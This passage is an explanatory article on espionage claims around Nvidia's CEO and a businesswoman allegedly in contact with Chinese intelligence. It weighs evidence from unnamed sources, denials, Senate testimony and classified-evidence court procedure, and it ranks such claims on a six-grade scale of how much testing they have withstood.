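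There is better evidence for the contact itself. Several people who knew of the intelligence reports told The New York Times that she was in touch with a ministry officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, according to the Khaleej Times. Huang later testified that his relationship with her lasted from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026. If both accounts are right, the known contacts began after the relationship did and overlapped with it for less than a year. The contacts are therefore weak evidence that the ministry arranged the relationship, though the ministry could have tried to exploit it later.

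Officials say the woman had contact with an intelligence officer, but nobody has publicly identified a secret that she obtained and passed on. The pattern is usually the reverse in cases that reached court. Linwei Ding's theft was clear, for example, but it was unclear whether it was linked to a state.

People on both sides of the argument had motives. A former official who worked on chip policy told The Washington Post that some of President Trump's national security staff wanted "to destroy the influence Jensen had over the president". Trump regarded Huang as a valuable ally and played down the intelligence at least twice when advisers raised it, according to the Khaleej Times. Unnamed sources don't damage their reputations by being wrong, and readers often can't tell which side they are on.

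### The denials and the company's review

The Chinese foreign ministry called the reports "groundless speculation" and a smear. Three days later it accused the United States of inventing spy stories to justify a technological "blockade", according to CNA's *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'*. The businesswoman did not respond to The New York Times, and Reuters could not reach her, so the public has not heard her side. Her former company has denied wrongdoing.

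Singapore's government said it had investigated her over suspected commercial offences, not espionage. It found insufficient evidence that she was involved in false declarations about server purchases. But police concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role in the company, and she received a stern warning and was banned from re-entering Singapore.

Nvidia's board announced an independent review on 8 November and said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. The board could truthfully say that before its investigators had found anything. Huang resigned on 12 November, after a report of a separate relationship with a subordinate.

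The board reinstated him on 23 November, though its investigation was to continue. Nvidia said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk, "based on" input from senior levels of the US government. That assurance is weaker than it seems, because Reuters' sources said officials had not formally debated their differing views before Huang left.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Nvidia Board Unanimously Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Even if that is correct, it would not show whether anybody had targeted him.

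### The December testimony

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had never given the businesswoman sensitive or confidential information and "did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He also said the government had never given him a defensive briefing, a warning that the FBI or another agency can give to someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting.

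The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that he conceded he had told neither the board nor the government about the relationship. According to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he has a security clearance, which requires holders to report foreign contacts, but he said his lawyers had advised him he did not need to disclose this one.

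The relationship continued after Nvidia stopped selling to the woman's company in June 2025. Huang did not recall discussing the ban with her, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. He confirmed that she later asked him for a job at Nvidia. He asked his team to speak to her, but the company did not hire her.

Lying to a congressional committee is a crime, which gives Huang's denials some weight. But he had strong reasons to deny sharing secrets, and several senators said they didn't believe him. He also could not know whether Chinese intelligence had recruited her. His testimony is good evidence only of what he did and believed. The board's investigators could test part of it against his messages.

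Huang admitted to the committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, something he and the company had long denied. He did not say that the woman's former company was involved, and Nvidia had found no proof that it was. Chip smuggling can happen without a spy close to the chief executive. A former Commerce official told CNN that China needed no intelligence operation to get Huang's support for chip sales, since he had argued for them in public.

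### Classified evidence in court

The memo about the businesswoman relied on electronic surveillance of her, so publishing that evidence would reveal to Chinese officers which phone or account American agencies could read.

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out what happens when a criminal case involves such material. Congress passed it to counter "graymail", in which a defendant who knows secrets threatens to reveal them at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges. The main steps are:

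1. The judge issues an order that stops the defence from sharing classified material. Defence lawyers usually need a security clearance to see it.
2. Prosecutors may ask the judge to let them give the defence a summary in place of a classified document. The judge can consider the request without the defence present.
3. A defendant who wants to use classified information must tell prosecutors beforehand what it is.
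4. The judge decides, usually in a closed hearing, whether the information is relevant and admissible. Prosecutors can then offer a summary or admit certain facts instead. The judge may accept this only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence.
5. If no substitute is good enough, the attorney general can still block disclosure. The judge must then normally dismiss the charge, or impose a lesser penalty such as excluding a witness's testimony.

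The procedure is meant to protect the defendant and the secret information, and it does much less to help outsiders learn what happened. A jury may convict partly on a summary that leaves out sensitive details, and if prosecutors drop a charge to protect a source, the public can't tell whether the hidden evidence was strong. The act also applies only after prosecutors have brought charges, so it gives the businesswoman in the Nvidia case no way to challenge the intelligence about her.

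The case of Wen Ho Lee shows what can happen when officials discuss secret suspicions with reporters. Lee, a Taiwanese-born American, was a nuclear scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In 1999 unnamed officials identified him to the press as a suspect in the loss of warhead designs to China. He spent about nine months in solitary confinement, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to China. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologised to him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid more than $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over the leaks.

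### Sealed files and one-sided papers

Judges commonly seal indictments until agents arrest the defendant, and they often seal search warrants while an inquiry continues. Grand jurors and prosecutors must also keep grand jury proceedings secret. A newspaper report that nobody faces charges can therefore only mean that nobody faces public charges. A person familiar with the Nvidia inquiries told WKYU that the Justice Department had sent the company subpoenas, some of them months earlier, and that investigators did not see Nvidia as a target.

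Grand jury secrecy protects people whom a grand jury decides not to indict, but it does little to protect them once the press has named them. Prosecutors don't normally announce that they have stopped investigating someone, so the public may hear nothing after the accusation.

Some evidence stays hidden even at an open trial. Federal law requires judges to protect trade secrets during a prosecution, because publishing them would worsen the harm from the theft. Outsiders may therefore have to accept the jury's finding that a training recipe was valuable and secret without being able to read the recipe themselves.

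Charging papers are easier to get, but prosecutors write them to persuade a judge or grand jury. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that federal prosecutors need not show a grand jury evidence that favours the accused, although Justice Department policy tells them to present such evidence when it is substantial. The defence's response often comes months later and gets less coverage. In the Alfozan case, readers who saw only the October filings would have missed the prosecutors' November concession that they knew of no evidence of spying.

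A careful reader can still learn a good deal from these papers by noting which allegations are specific. The defence can dispute a dated message or a bank transfer, and a jury can check it, but "ties to" a government may mean anything from a salary to a conference invitation.

### Why a firm keeps quiet or speaks

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a suspected employee, because publicity can alarm investors and customers, alert the suspect, spoil an FBI inquiry and invite a defamation suit. Companies listed in the United States must report a cybersecurity incident, which could include an insider's theft of data, within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But each company decides for itself whether an incident is material, and the attorney general can delay the report for reasons of national security.

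Companies also have reasons to warn about spies. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he assumed that foreign spies had already obtained sensitive information from American AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. He asked the government to help. His view is consistent with Coxon's claim, and he was better placed to see security reports. But he described no incident that an outsider could check, and his warning supported policies he already wanted, such as strict limits on selling AI chips to China.

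Outsiders can learn very little from a firm's silence, because a firm would decline to comment whether it had no spies, had failed to detect them, or was secretly helping the FBI watch one.

### Denials and friendly contacts

Governments almost always deny espionage. If a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and China would deny it 99% of the time if it were true and always if it were false, the denial should lower the reader's estimate only to 49.7%. Because China would almost certainly deny the claim either way, the denial is almost no evidence of innocence, and it is not evidence of guilt. A denial helps more when it contains checkable facts, as when Alfozan's lawyers counted his earlier one-way flights.

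Contact with foreign officials is harder to interpret. According to the Hindustan Times, some US officials considered the businesswoman's links to Chinese intelligence circumstantial because China's security services often require business leaders to stay in contact with them. Intelligence analysts also thought the Ministry of State Security had almost certainly noticed her, since she had posted photographs of herself with Huang on the Chinese app WeChat. An officer would have had reason to contact her whether or not she agreed to help.

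An invented example shows that the strength of this evidence depends on how common such contact is. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that someone in her position works for the service. Suppose also that everyone who works for it has contact with one of its officers. If 5% of comparable people who do not work for the service also have such contact, learning of hers raises the probability to 69%. If 30% do, it rises only to 27%. Two officials who agree on the facts of her case but not on how common such contact is could therefore disagree about whether she was probably a spy.

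Additional facts can reduce the uncertainty, as the dossier and the timing of the first payment did in the Twitter case. Representative Jim Himes, the incoming chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said officials did not know "whether she was tasked by the Chinese, whether she was witting". Any evidence on either question might be in her messages or the ministry's files.

### A scale for public claims

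The scale below ranks claims by how much testing they have withstood, not by how likely they are to be true. An anonymous source's claim may be true, and a jury can reach the wrong verdict.

| Grade | What supports the claim | Claim at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person's opinion, with no evidence | Coxon: China has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2 | Unnamed people describe evidence that outsiders cannot see | Chinese intelligence recruited a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive |
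| 3 | A government agency takes formal public responsibility for the claim, but no court has tested it | The State Department: five Chinese entities engaged in or benefited from the Ding theft |
| 4 | A judge or grand jury finds probable cause | Alfozan secretly recorded conversations at OpenAI, which he denies |
| 5 | A guilty plea, or a conviction still open to appeal | Ding stole Google's trade secrets; Ping Li conspired to act as an agent of China |
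| 6 | A conviction upheld on appeal | Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, conspired to steal aviation secrets; Xiaoqing Zheng conspired to commit economic espionage |

Claims in the same case can have different grades. The recording charge against Alfozan is grade 4, but the claim that Saudi Arabia directed him is not, because prosecutors have not charged it. Abouammo's conviction as a Saudi agent is grade 6 because the Ninth Circuit upheld it and the Supreme Court's later decision did not concern it.

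A claim's grade can also fall. Ding's espionage convictions were at grade 5 until the judge's August ruling, and it would be wrong to describe him as convicted of espionage unless the government wins its appeal.

A claim is no better supported when a prominent person repeats it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Senator Elizabeth Warren, in her opening statement at the December hearing, spoke of Huang's affair with "the suspected Chinese spy". The word "suspected" was accurate, but her remark added no evidence to the anonymous reports.

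Grade 2 claims also vary widely in strength. The claim that the businesswoman had contact with a Chinese intelligence officer is stronger, because sources described the contact to several news organisations, and officials who disagreed about her role reportedly accepted that it happened. The claim that she was recruited is weaker, because the FBI's own assessment went against it, according to Reuters' sources.
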